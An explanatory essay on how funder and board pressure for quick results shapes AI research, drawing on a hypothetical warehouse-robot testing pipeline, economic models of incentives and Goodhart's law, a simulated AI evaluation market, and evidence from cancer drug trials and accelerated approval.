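# Pressure from funders and boards for deployable results in AI research

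## Who funds and governs AI research, and what they accept as a result

AI research costs money long before it produces anything usable, so funders and the directors of research organisations have to judge its progress along the way. They can seldom wait for a finished system and instead accept earlier evidence, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a success in simulation, or a trial with an engineer standing by. Which evidence they accept, and when they insist on something closer to real use, affects what researchers work on and how carefully they test it.

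### Funders

A funder pays for research and can attach conditions to the money; in medicine and defence, it is usually called a sponsor. Investors such as venture capital funds buy shares in a company and are expected to earn a return for the people whose money they manage. A parent company pays for a laboratory it owns, as Alphabet does for Google DeepMind, and answers to its own shareholders. Government agencies spend taxes on a public purpose and answer to a legislature. A foundation gives away a donor's money and has no shareholders or voters to satisfy, but it must keep to its charitable purpose and answer to whichever authority regulates charities.

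AI receives far more private money than public money. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts US public contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, and US private investment at $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. Companies also build nearly all the prominent systems. The research group Epoch AI keeps a hand-picked list of notable models, and of the 95 from 2025, Stanford HAI counted 87 from industry and one from a university.

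A funder's responsibilities influence what it accepts as a result. Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, explained this in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS. He said that industry wants a business case and a broad customer base quickly, while the defence department may have to use AI where an adversary forces it to, sometimes for life-and-death decisions. Yet DARPA does not always want a working device. Turek said its investments range from creating a research community to building a capability for soldiers as fast as possible. A well-cited paper might serve the first aim well but be nearly worthless for the second.

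### What a board does that a funder does not

A board can give an organisation orders, whereas a funder can set terms and walk away. The board consists of the directors legally responsible for the organisation, who appoint its chief executive and may hold power over releases. Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which covers the many US companies incorporated in that state, places a corporation's business and affairs under the board's direction unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. In its principles of corporate governance, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives boards the job of guiding strategy and budgets, setting performance objectives, deciding how much risk the company will accept, and choosing the chief executive and replacing that person when necessary.

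Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, according to *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide. The OECD interprets the duty of care as a duty to act on a fully informed basis, so a director who must approve a product based on a benchmark score has to decide whether the score is enough information. Delaware defers to the business judgement of directors who act loyally and carefully, which leaves that decision largely to them.

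In practice, funders and boards overlap. An investor may nominate a director, and a parent company may pick most of them. Under the OECD's principles, these directors still owe their loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, not to the parent that controls it, though this duty is harder to follow when the parent also funds the company.

### The levers

Funders apply pressure most visibly by releasing money at milestones. A milestone is a result, agreed in advance, on which further money or permission depends. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions, known as the *Heilmeier Catechism*, that the agency still puts to every proposed research programme. They cover cost and duration, and the last is about the "mid-term and final 'exams'" used to check for success. The people who set these exams have a good deal of influence over what researchers do in the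 years before them.

Computing time can matter as much as cash. The leading models train for more than 100 days at a stretch, according to Stanford HAI, and a team without the chips cannot run the experiment however well it pays its people. Managers also control staffing, and can open posts, close a team, or move researchers from a long project to a product due in spring.

Control over permission to publish is a less visible form of influence. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers released 80 without their training code and made the code open source for 4, which leaves outsiders little to check a claim against. The last form of influence is the decision to release a system, either to the public or inside the company. Release can be partial, as with the 45 of the 95 models that developers offered through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's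 machines.

An outside investor's leverage is mostly limited to control over milestone payments, while a board, or a parent company acting through one, can use all the forms of leverage listed.

### A warehouse robot, from score to routine use

A hypothetical company writes a controller, the software that determines how a robot arm puts goods on warehouse shelves. It tests the controller in four steps. The figures are also hypothetical, and only their proportions matter.

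| Step | Placements | Success | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 1,000 stored problems | 96% | $500 | 1 day |
| Simulation | 50,000 simulated | 93% | $40,000 | 1 month |
| Supervised trial | 2,000 real | 88% | $400,000 | 3 months |
| Routine use | 500,000 real | 85% | $5 million | 1 year |

The benchmark is a file of photographed shelves, each with an item to place and a list of acceptable spots. After a day of testing, the company knows that its controller usually picks an acceptable spot, and does so more often than last year's controller, but not whether the arm can get the item there. Roboticists know this problem well. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) describes errors on training or test data as no guide to whether a policy, the rule a robot uses to choose its movements, will succeed.

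In the simulator, boxes have weight and can fall over. The company spends most of the month modelling its shelves, and learns whether the movements are physically possible and which version of the controller is best. Once a simulator exists, running it takes little computing. *RoboWorld* (2026) replayed a real-world robot benchmark for eight policies in about 100 hours of computing on H100 chips, used a language model to judge success, and got a ranking close to the real one. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compares policies from 20 starting positions per task, in simulation and on real hardware. The simulated scores correlated with the real ones but were slightly higher. A simulator of this quality is decent for choosing between candidates, but less reliable for predicting how often the best one will succeed. Small differences from reality can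 also mislead anyone who keeps tuning a controller to raise its simulated score, as *Contact-Anchored Policies* also points out.

Some researchers explicitly state the limits of such a result. *Reconstruction and Discrete-Event Simulation Assessment* (2026) compares a formula for the working time of a warehouse picking robot with a simulation of the same robot. The average gap over 174 scenarios is under 1%, but the conclusion warns that this agreement does not validate either against a physical warehouse.

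In the supervised trial, the arm works in a real building, with an engineer and a stop button beside it. The company now encounters problems that nobody modelled, such as torn packaging or a shelf bent by a forklift. The trial costs ten times as much as the simulation because one arm can't run a thousand trials at once. People must also log the outcomes and reset the scene, as *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes. Evaluators therefore limit the number of trials, and *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses at most 100. The host site can also restrict what is tested. *RoboBPP* (2025) checked its box-packing simulator in the warehouse of Deli, an office-supplies manufacturer, and found that boxes that stayed in place in simulation also did so when the real arm packed them. But the site's operating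 constraints limited the check to software that the industrial partner already had, so most of the benchmark's methods were not tested on real boxes.

Routine use means working ordinary shifts with ordinary stock and without close supervision. Amazon has come close to this with a robot. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that had put more than 500,000 items onto fabric shelves in a large warehouse. Human observers checked its latest 100,000 attempts. It succeeded in 85.86% and failed but kept hold of the item in 9.31%. The other 4.83% ended in a defect, most often something falling to the floor. It damaged goods 244 times (0.24%). In March 2025 the robots averaged 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor.

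The damage rate matters most because Hudson and colleagues consider the system commercially viable only if damage stays very low. If the true rate is their 0.24% and placements are independent, a trial of 100 placements would show no damage about 78% of the time. The invented company's 2,000 supervised placements would produce around five broken items, too few to tell a rate of 0.24% from one twice as high. The company therefore needs a great many placements as well as realistic conditions, and those placements take months.

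### Where the line falls

The benchmark score and the simulated success are intermediate results, which are findings obtained without real use. The 85% from a year of ordinary shifts is a deployment-relevant result, which is a finding about how a system performs, or what it causes, in the conditions in which it will be used. These effects can extend well beyond the arm. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows of the shelves, the human workers would stow 4.5% faster overall and would not need step ladders, which a test of the arm alone could not have shown.

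The supervised trial belongs somewhere in between, depending on details such as who chose the stock. Even inside a working warehouse, the distinction is a matter of degree. In Amazon's, a person screened every item and kept some, such as liquids, away from the robot, so the 85.86% describes eligible goods only. The designers had aimed for 300 items an hour. The robot's standard planning method averaged 308 in a test at a single workcell, but its monthly average was 224. If a funder had set a milestone of "300 an hour, in the warehouse", the robot would have passed or failed depending on which average was reported.

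In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is an early measurement accepted in place of the outcome that matters, such as tumour shrinkage in place of survival. The US drug regulator, the FDA, stresses that a surrogate only predicts the benefit and does not measure it. Trials that use surrogates can be shorter and need fewer patients. For example, enough trials have shown that lowering systolic blood pressure reduces strokes, so the maker of a new blood-pressure drug does not have to wait for strokes to happen. Of the new drugs the FDA approved between 2010 and 2012, 45% were approved on the basis of a surrogate.

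Two features of the medical practice are useful here. The FDA calls a surrogate validated only after clinical trials have shown that it predicts the benefit. For serious diseases, it may accept a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to do so, but the company must then confirm the benefit in trials after approval. Even validated surrogates can mislead, and some treatments that improved one in one setting turned out to be useless or harmful in another, usually because they had effects that the surrogate did not capture. Running the same policies in a simulator and on a real robot arm is validation in this sense, though with 20 starting positions per task it is limited.

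### Usefulness, speed and revenue

Complaints about pressure for deployable results often treat different demands as one, though they can conflict. Pressure for usefulness, the demand that the controller work on real shelves, makes testing longer. The last two steps add fifteen months and $5.4 million to the invented company's plan. Pressure for an answer by some date favours stopping at the simulator, which gives one within about a month for under a hundredth of the full cost.

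The effect of pressure for revenue depends on who is paying. A warehouse owner who bears the cost of broken goods will want to know the damage rate. An investor deciding on the next round may be content with a high benchmark score, and a company short of cash may ship before anyone has measured the damage rate. Funders may also support useful work that has no prospect of revenue. DARPA paid for a contest between an AI system and a human fighter pilot, an experiment that Turek told CSIS had no real commercial driver.

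Three questions follow. How do funders and boards weigh a cheap early result against an expensive late one? How does their choice affect which problems scientists pick and how fast they work, and does pressure for deployable results correct misleading tests more often than it cuts careful work short? How does their choice affect safety evaluation, the testing meant to find out whether a system can or will cause serious harm?

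Serious harm is usually rarer than a torn book cover, so the last question is harder to answer on a schedule. If the hypothetical arm completed its 2,000 supervised placements without injuring anyone, the company could rule out, with 95% confidence, only injury rates above about one in 670 placements. Half a million injury-free placements in routine use would lower that bound to about one in 170,000, but the arm would have been working near people for a year by then.

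## Economic models of why funders favour quick and visible results

The hypothetical warehouse company gets a benchmark score in a day but needs more than a year to learn how its robot arm performs in routine use. Economists have studied how such delays affect which projects get funded, what happens to work that nobody can measure well, and how to pay for research that will probably fail at first. Their models are simple, and each conclusion depends on a few assumptions that may not hold for AI.

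### Why slow projects lose money first

Commercialisation lag is the time between an invention and its first sale or use. Society and the company selling a cure would both rather have it now than in ten years, so a shortage of slow projects does not by itself show that anyone has chosen badly. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) explains why a company's interest in a project may fall faster than society's as the lag grows.

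In the model, a company has an invention and must decide at once whether to pay cost *c* to bring it to market. The work takes *L* years and succeeds with probability *p*. If it succeeds, the company earns profit *π* each year while a patent keeps imitators out, and nothing after that. The patent runs for *T* years from the invention, so longer testing leaves fewer years of protected sales. Society gains value *v* from the product each year until something better replaces it.

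Both sides count later years for less. Society multiplies each further year by a discount factor δ, which combines ordinary interest with the risk that the product becomes obsolete. The company multiplies by ηδ. If η is 1, the company is as patient as society, and anything lower represents excess impatience, which might arise because managers care too much about this year's results. Adding up the discounted years gives two quantities:

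Effective monopoly life = p × [(ηδ)ᴸ − (ηδ)ᵀ] ÷ (1 − ηδ)

Effective total life = p × δᴸ ÷ (1 − δ)

The company goes ahead with a project if monopoly life times π is at least *c*, whereas society would want it to go ahead if total life times *v* is at least *c*. Some projects meet society's condition but not the company's, so nobody does them.

Monopoly life divided by total life is the share of the product's useful life during which it earns the company anything. The table shows this share for a 20-year patent and δ = 0.95, first for a company with no excess impatience and then for one with η = 0.95.

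| Years from invention to sale | Patient company | Impatient company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 18 | 10% | 4% |

The patient company's share falls as the lag grows only because the patent is running out. If patents never expired, or if the clock started at the first sale, its share would be the same for every lag. Impatience lowers the share further, and would do so even with a perfect patent system. Budish and colleagues tested the model on cancer trials. Their data fit the prediction but don't show which of the two causes matters more.

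Two imaginary products illustrate the distortion. A vaccine given to men at 20 to prevent prostate cancer would be very valuable, but the trial would outlast the patent because the disease usually develops after 50. A drug that extends the lives of late-stage patients from six months to eight is worth far less to society, but a company can test it quickly and sell it for most of the patent's term.

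Besides lag, private and social value differ because companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. No profit-seeking company would run an expensive trial of whether a certain pattern of exercise prevents heart disease, because anyone could use the answer for free. Even for drugs, which patents protect well, Budish and colleagues cite estimates that companies capture only 2% to 20% of the social value. Some safety research is also hard to profit from, because a laboratory that discovers and publishes a general way in which AI systems fail helps its competitors as much as itself.

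When the model is applied to AI, the patent term doesn't matter if rivals cannot copy a product, and impatience is the only remaining reason to favour quick results. But a lead over competitors can work much like a patent. Suppose rivals will match a new capability 24 months after its invention, whatever the inventor does. An inventor who spends six months on testing then has 18 months of exclusive sales, while one who spends 18 months has six. This example extends the model, since Budish and colleagues leave out research races and business stealing, where a company profits by taking a rival's customers. They also treat the cost as a single payment at the start, so their company cannot stop halfway, as a funder who pays at milestones can.

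### What an early result is worth

Two funders can agree on every fact about two projects and still choose differently because they discount future returns at different rates. In a hypothetical example, project A pays 100 after one year, and project B, which costs the same, pays 200 after six. A funder who discounts at 5% a year values A at 95 today and B at 149, and picks B. A funder who discounts at 25% values A at 80 and B at 52, and picks A.

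The second funder is right to choose A if equally risky investments elsewhere earn 25%. But if it uses that rate because its fund must return investors' money in three years, or because its manager will have changed jobs by year six, it rejects B for reasons unrelated to B's merits.

Now suppose B produces an intermediate result after two years, and a good result releases the payoff then, as a surrogate endpoint can for a drug. If the result is right, B pays 200 in year two, which the impatient funder values at 128. If it is wrong, B pays nothing. B is therefore worth 128 times the probability that the result is right, and beats A only if that probability is above 62.5%.

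The same arithmetic gives how reliable the early result must be for each funder to release B early instead of waiting until year six. The patient funder gains little from saving four years and should wait unless the early result is right at least 82% of the time. The impatient funder's threshold is 41%, so it should sometimes release B even when the early result is more likely to be wrong than right.

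These thresholds assume that a wrong release does no harm beyond the lost payoff. If it also does 200 worth of damage, and the funder has to pay for it, the impatient funder needs to be 81% sure before choosing B over A. If the damage falls on other people, the funder's own threshold stays at 62.5%.

Using a benchmark score as the early result has another drawback. A surrogate endpoint in medicine gets the drug to patients sooner, but a benchmark milestone may only get the laboratory its next payment sooner. B then becomes a two-year project for the laboratory, while its users still wait until year six for a working system.

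### When a proxy may stand in for an outcome

Much depends on how often the early result is right. Budish and colleagues analyse an "ideal" surrogate, one that correlates perfectly with the outcome of interest. Accepting such a surrogate raises both company profits and social welfare. If the time needed to see an effect on the surrogate is also unrelated to the time needed to see one on survival, accepting it eliminates the bias against slow projects. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and that an invalid surrogate could increase research spending without saving any lives.

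The statistician Ross Prentice set out criteria for a valid surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), usually stated as four conditions. The treatment must change the surrogate, the treatment must change the real outcome, and the surrogate and the outcome must be related. The fourth condition is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once a patient's surrogate reading is known, knowing which treatment the patient received adds no information about the outcome.

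The last condition matters most. Suppose two versions of the warehouse controller both place 93% of items correctly in simulation. If the simulation is a valid proxy for performance in the building, it should not matter which version the company installs. If one grips harder and breaks more goods, the simulated score does not capture part of the difference between them, even if scores closely track real performance across other controllers.

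A well-known example from medicine is prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein measured in the blood. PSA levels rise with the extent of prostate cancer, but Budish and colleagues point out that PSA is not a mechanism by which the cancer progresses. A drug could therefore lower PSA without helping anyone live longer.

Showing that a proxy satisfies the last condition is difficult. A trial can reveal an effect that the proxy missed, but a trial that finds none may have been too small. Checking also requires measuring the real outcome, which takes the time the proxy was supposed to save. The proxy saves time later, on new treatments that resemble the ones already tested. A drug that works by a new mechanism needs a fresh check. By the same reasoning, so does an AI system trained in a new way, even if last year's systems that did well on the benchmark also did well in use.

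### Strong rewards and neglected work

Suppose a laboratory wants a researcher both to make a system more capable and to find out how it could cause serious harm. Benchmarks measure capability fairly well, but a month of careful work on potential harms may produce nothing that a manager can count. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyse this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, with schoolteachers as their leading example. Standardised tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so critics of paying teachers by test results argued that a fixed salary would be better than rewarding only what tests can measure.

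In the model, an employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. The worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. Call the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work B₁, and of one more unit of unmeasured work B₂. Let *k* be the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. The best rate is then

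α = (B₁ − k × B₂) ÷ (1 + a term for noise)

The noise term grows with the error in the measurement and with the worker's dislike of risky pay. For an example without that term, suppose a unit of capability work is worth 10 and displaces half a unit of safety work. If a unit of safety work is worth 4, the laboratory should pay 8 for each unit of capability work. If safety work is worth 20, the laboratory should pay nothing extra for capability work, even though it values that work and can measure it perfectly, and if safety work is worth 30, the best rate is negative.

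A more accurate capability benchmark would not remove this problem, because it would reduce the noise term without changing the numerator. When the numerator is zero, the optimal reward is also zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also work through an extreme case in which a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can measure how late the job is but not how carefully it is done, and a job done without any care is worthless. The builder finds an hour spent on speed as tiring as an hour spent on care. Any bonus for finishing on time then leads the builder to put all their effort into speed, so a fixed fee is best even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The result depends on people doing some work without extra pay. A laboratory that pays its safety researchers plain salaries likewise relies on them to care about the problem.

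If effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, *k* is negative and the argument reverses, so the employer should reward the measured task more strongly. For example, a tool for tracing why a system gave a wrong answer might serve a product team and a safety team equally well. People who disagree about whether commercial pressure harms safety work are often disagreeing about the sign of *k*. The two tasks usually compete for hours and computing time but can share knowledge, so the sign may differ between a busy month before a launch and a decade of research.

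Besides weaker rewards, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest grouping the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and giving the rest to someone else, with weak ones. In a laboratory, safety evaluators' pay would then not depend on benchmark scores or launch dates. But somebody still divides staff and chips between the two teams, and if that person's bonus depends on launches, they have a reason to give the safety evaluators too little.

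The other remedy is to restrict competing activities by rule. Employers do this most when they can't measure the work they want, which is why a salesperson on commission may be allowed to run private errands during office hours when a bureaucrat on a fixed wage is not. A ban on release before the safety evaluation ends is one such rule. It protects time for the evaluation, but a team in a hurry can still comply by doing a shallow one.

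The model assumes that the employer wants both tasks done and knows what each is worth. For safety work, B₂ is disputed. A funder who would bear none of the harm might put it near zero and pay for capability alone, without making any mistake about incentives. Redesigning jobs would not help in that case. The funder would have to bear more of the cost of the harm, for instance through legal liability.

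### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tended to break down when governments relied on them to control the money supply. The shift of effort in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is one way this can happen. Test scores may track a child's education fairly well until schools start paying teachers for high scores, after which teachers drop whatever the tests leave out.

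Cheating is another problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

A score can also mislead when nobody has cheated or even changed what they work on. A laboratory might train 20 equally good versions of a system, with chance typically moving each benchmark score up or down by 2 points. If it published only the best score, it would overstate the system's ability by about 3.7 points on average.

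Goodhart's law also makes it harder to validate a proxy. Training aimed at a benchmark is a new treatment, in Prentice's sense, and it can raise the score without making the model more useful. A check done before anyone was aiming at the score does not cover this. Project B's early result may be right 70% of the time when the funder first considers it but 55% of the time once a payment depends on it, which is enough to push B below A.

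The law applies more strongly when a team can reach the target without building a better system. If the easiest way to raise a score is to build a better system, pressure on the score produces better systems. This is the best argument for milestones set in real use, because half a million placements in a working warehouse are hard to fake. These milestones are still measures, though. A funder who switches from paying for benchmark scores to paying for items stowed per hour gets closer to what the warehouse owner wants, but also gives the team a reason to run the arm faster even if it damages more goods, unless the contract counts damage too.

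### Paying for research that fails at first

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker knows how to do both jobs, but a researcher often doesn't know whether an approach will work until somebody has tried it. Gustavo Manso modelled this situation in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). Over two periods, his researcher can use an established method with a known chance of success, try a new one with an unknown chance, or do nothing. The new method looks worse at first, but one success with it would make it look better than the established one. The funder sees only successes and failures.

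A three-year version with invented numbers shows why the terms of the grant matter. The researcher makes one attempt a year. The established method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 30% chance of working every time and otherwise never works, so a single attempt shows whether it works.

In a simple example, a researcher who keeps to the established method can expect 1.5 successes in three years. One who tries a new method first, and goes back if it fails, can expect 1.6, although the first year will probably produce nothing. If the funder cancels the grant after a failed first year, the expected successes fall to 1.0 for the established method and 0.9 for the new one, so a sensible researcher chooses the established method. The funder saves the unspent money but loses the plan with the higher expected return over three years.

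Manso's contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure and pays well for later success. In some cases it pays more after an early failure than after an early success, because early success is more likely with the established method and a bonus for it would encourage researchers to avoid the new one. The funder can't pay everyone regardless of results, since a researcher who does nothing also fails early. The reward for later success gives researchers a reason to work.

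Researchers have little reason to believe a funder's promise to tolerate failure if the funder can cancel the project each year, which is why Manso emphasises job security and long-term commitments. He also recommends prompt feedback on performance, since a researcher who learns quickly that a new method has failed can return to the old one. So an early benchmark score can be useful information for an exploratory project, even where tying payment to that score would discourage exploration.

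Patience is not always the best policy. If the funder only wants more of what the established method already delivers, ordinary pay for success works better and costs less. Manso also assumes that everyone can recognise a success. In AI research, the first sign of success is often a proxy, and a funder with ten failing projects has to guess which deserve another year.

### A simulated market for AI evaluation

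These models have at most a few actors, and their funders do not observe one another or follow the news. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a whole market, with six AI developers, an evaluator that runs benchmarks, a regulator, a media outlet, 51 groups of consumers and four kinds of funder: venture capital, corporate, government and foundation. Each run lasts 40 rounds, and each round represents a month.

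Every developer's system has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication, and agentic work (carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools). A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus some noise. The evaluator publishes the best score so far, so published scores never fall. Developers can't see the weights and have to infer them from their scores. Each month they divide their budgets between research, safety and product work.

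In the simulation, consumers choose a system partly by its leaderboard rank, but their satisfaction depends on its true abilities and on what they need. The main outcome is the gap between a system's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs most resemble that benchmark. The simulation has a version of Goodhart's law built in. Reasoning carries about 26% of the weight across the 13 benchmarks but makes up 18% of consumers' needs at the start. Safety carries about 15% of the weight, while its share of consumers' needs reaches 22% by the end. When developers choose which abilities to improve, they give 80% of the weight to what they think the benchmarks reward. Dave and colleagues fixed this figure in advance for every run.

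The simulation has two versions. In one, simple rules determine every decision. In the other, language models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.6, play the developers' strategy teams, the regulator and the funders. Each condition had 50 runs with rules and 10 with Sonnet.

None of the formulas for the rule-based funders includes a benchmark score, even though Dave and colleagues describe capital as flowing towards high scorers, which makes it more valuable to optimise for benchmarks. Venture funds favour growth in market share and good press, avoid developers with a record of incidents, and do not fund open-source developers. Corporate funders consider the size of a developer's market share, its press and its incidents, while government and foundation funders reward growth and a clean record. A high score can influence these funders only indirectly, mainly by attracting consumers.

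The language models that play funders receive the leaderboard, which includes each developer's recent gains. In one test run, a simulated corporate funder cited a two-month jump in an open-source developer's scores as one reason for backing it. The experimenters had just raised that developer's abilities and inserted a news story about its success, and they treat the run only as a check that such news reaches the simulated actors.

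The simulation therefore assumes that money follows scores, and Dave and colleagues label this as an assumption. They also tried removing parts of the market one at a time. Without incidents, the leading developer consistently finished with a larger share, 78% to 82% compared with 59% to 74% in matched runs. Removing the funders gave no reliable result in either direction. The simulation can be used to test whether funders make benchmark-chasing worse, but its results do not yet show whether they do.

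The main experiment tests private holdout benchmarks, whose questions and weighting the evaluator keeps secret. When Dave and colleagues switched all 13 benchmarks from public to private in the language-model runs, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on ten of them, as one would expect given that developers can't train for questions they haven't seen. In all ten runs, however, the gap widened on the other three benchmarks, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

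The clinical benchmark shows why. It mostly tests knowledge, but the private version shifts some of the weight to reasoning. Developers are stronger at reasoning because the benchmarks as a group reward it more, so their clinical scores rise without any benefit to their clinical users. In a control condition, the private benchmarks kept the public weights. Depending on the benchmark, the gap then widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce.

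In the rule-based runs, secrecy barely changed what the simulated developers built. Dave and colleagues rescored the systems from the end of those runs with both sets of weights, and attribute 93% to 96% of the change in the gaps to the scoring alone. They did not repeat this breakdown for the language-model runs, where developers might react more to secrecy. So far, the result is mainly about what a secret test measures, and gives little support to the idea that secrecy makes developers behave better.

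Which benchmarks get worse also depends on the other benchmarks in the set. When the rule-based market began with an additional benchmark for specialist expertise, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened, though the gap for instruction following still did. The gaps for four of the 13 benchmarks also switch between shrinking and widening when they are measured against only the consumers who care most about safety.

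Dave and colleagues chose the benchmark weights themselves and had to judge what each group of consumers needs. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and write that it "predicts no real market". They have not tested whether any real private benchmark shifts credit the way their clinical one does.

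## Natural experiments in medicine and company research

To test these models, economists need cases in which the wait for a result changes but little else does. Nobody can arrange that for a whole industry, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which a rule or an accident changes conditions for some projects or companies but not for similar ones. The best examples concern cancer drugs, company boards and research grants. None is about AI, and some are much stronger evidence of cause than others.

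### Cancer trials from 1973 to 2011

It is hard to tell whether companies avoid slow research, because a project that nobody started leaves no record. The gaps are easier to see in cancer research. Doctors classify patients by the organ where the cancer began and how far it has spread, so an economist can list every group of patients and count the trials open to each. The group's survival rate also predicts how long a trial would take, because a trial usually has to show that a drug helps patients live longer, and that takes years in people who would have lived for years anyway.

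Budish and colleagues illustrate their model of commercialisation lag with two prostate cancer trials. A biotechnology company funded the first, which enrolled men whose cancer had spread, followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took three years. The National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, funded the second, which enrolled men with early-stage cancer, followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years.

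Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. The table gives approximate totals. A trial open to several stages counts once for each stage.

| Patients | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned after treatment | Poor, but not recorded | 17,000 |
| Cancer has spread to distant organs | 10% | 12,000 |
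| Cancer has spread nearby | 50% | 10,000 |
| Cancer is still in one place | 70% | 6,000 |
| No cancer yet (prevention) | Not applicable | 500 |

Across the 201 groups, each ten-percentage-point increase in five-year survival is associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients, or for the years of life they lose to each cancer, barely changes the figure.

This correlation has other possible explanations. Early-stage cancers may offer scientists fewer promising ideas, or dying patients may be willing to pay more for treatment. Even if long trials deter companies, avoiding them isn't necessarily a bad choice, since society also prefers quick results. Budish and colleagues therefore made two further comparisons.

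### Blood cancers and public money

Doctors can often tell from blood cells and bone marrow whether a drug has put leukaemia or lymphoma into remission, and the FDA accepts these measurements as grounds for approval. Among the 39 cancer drug approvals from 1990 to 2002 for which Budish and colleagues found usable records, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53% of the others. A leukaemia drug trial therefore doesn't have to run much longer when patients survive longer.

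If waiting deters research, blood cancers with good survival rates should have many trials. Blood cancers as a group have about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number of trials does not fall as survival improves.

Blood cancers are unlikely to attract more research just because they are easier to study, even though a doctor can sample blood far more easily than a lung tumour. If ease of study were the reason, the deadliest blood cancers should also have more trials than other equally deadly cancers, but the numbers are similar. Patients with these cancers die so soon that a surrogate saves little time. This check cannot rule out some advantage peculiar to the slower blood cancers. From the same comparison, Budish and colleagues estimate that cutting a year from the commercialisation lag raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

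The second comparison is between public and private funders, which both run fewer trials on patients who live longer. For each ten-point rise in the survival rate, public trials fall by 8.6% and private ones by roughly another 4.4%. The registry lists about 120 trials with a named funder that lasted more than 20 years, the length of a patent. Public bodies funded essentially all of them, except for six whose dates look like typing errors.

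The figures for publicly funded trials are an imperfect guide to what society would choose. The registry names a funder for only about half of the trials. Public agencies may also fund long trials because companies don't. If so, the contrast would exaggerate how differently the two would behave if each acted alone, but companies would still be leaving long trials unfunded.

The history of cancer prevention supports the same conclusion. When Budish and colleagues wrote their paper, the FDA had approved only six drugs to prevent cancer, and each had depended on a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial. Cervical cancer vaccines reached the market because their makers could measure infection with the virus that causes the disease instead of waiting decades for tumours to appear. Tamoxifen was already a breast cancer treatment when a publicly funded trial showed that it could also prevent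 the disease in women at high risk.

### How many years of life did the wait cost?

Budish and colleagues also estimated what faster trials might have achieved. They worked out how survival in 2003 depended on survival in 1973 for blood cancers, then applied the same relationship to all other cancers. They estimated that five-year survival for those other cancers would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. That is about 1.07 extra years of life per patient, or around 890,000 life-years across the Americans diagnosed in 2003.

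Budish and colleagues value a life-year at $100,000, which puts the loss at $89 billion. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion, or about 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years. They warn that the total does not measure how badly companies choose, because society would gain from faster trials even if companies were already making the right choices.

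A bigger problem is that the calculation treats every cancer as if it had a surrogate as good as the blood count is for leukaemia. For most cancers, trials use tumour shrinkage (the response rate) or progression-free survival, the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes these measures as weakly to moderately linked to how long or how well patients live. The FDA has nevertheless approved drugs on such evidence since 1992, so there is a record of how often the evidence turned out to be right.

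### Accelerated approval

Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug based on a promising but unproven surrogate while the company runs a confirmatory trial. The trial behind the initial approval is often small and may have no control group. After the confirmatory trial, the FDA is supposed to either convert the approval to a regular one or withdraw it. Each approval covers one use of a drug, such as a particular cancer at a particular stage, so a single drug can have several.

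Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs granted from 2013 to 2017, each for more than five years (*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, *JAMA*, 2024). In 20 cases (43%), a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. In 19 it showed neither, and the other seven had no results yet. Still, the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval and withdrawn only ten, so at least nine were converted without evidence of either benefit.

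The confirmatory trials often measured another surrogate. Liu and colleagues examined 48 conversions of approvals granted between 2013 and 2023 and found that 19 were based on overall survival. Most of the rest relied on progression-free survival or tumour shrinkage. In one case, the FDA converted the approval even though the confirmatory trial had failed. In 30 of the 48, the regular approval was for a different use, typically an earlier stage of treatment, so the original question could remain unanswered.

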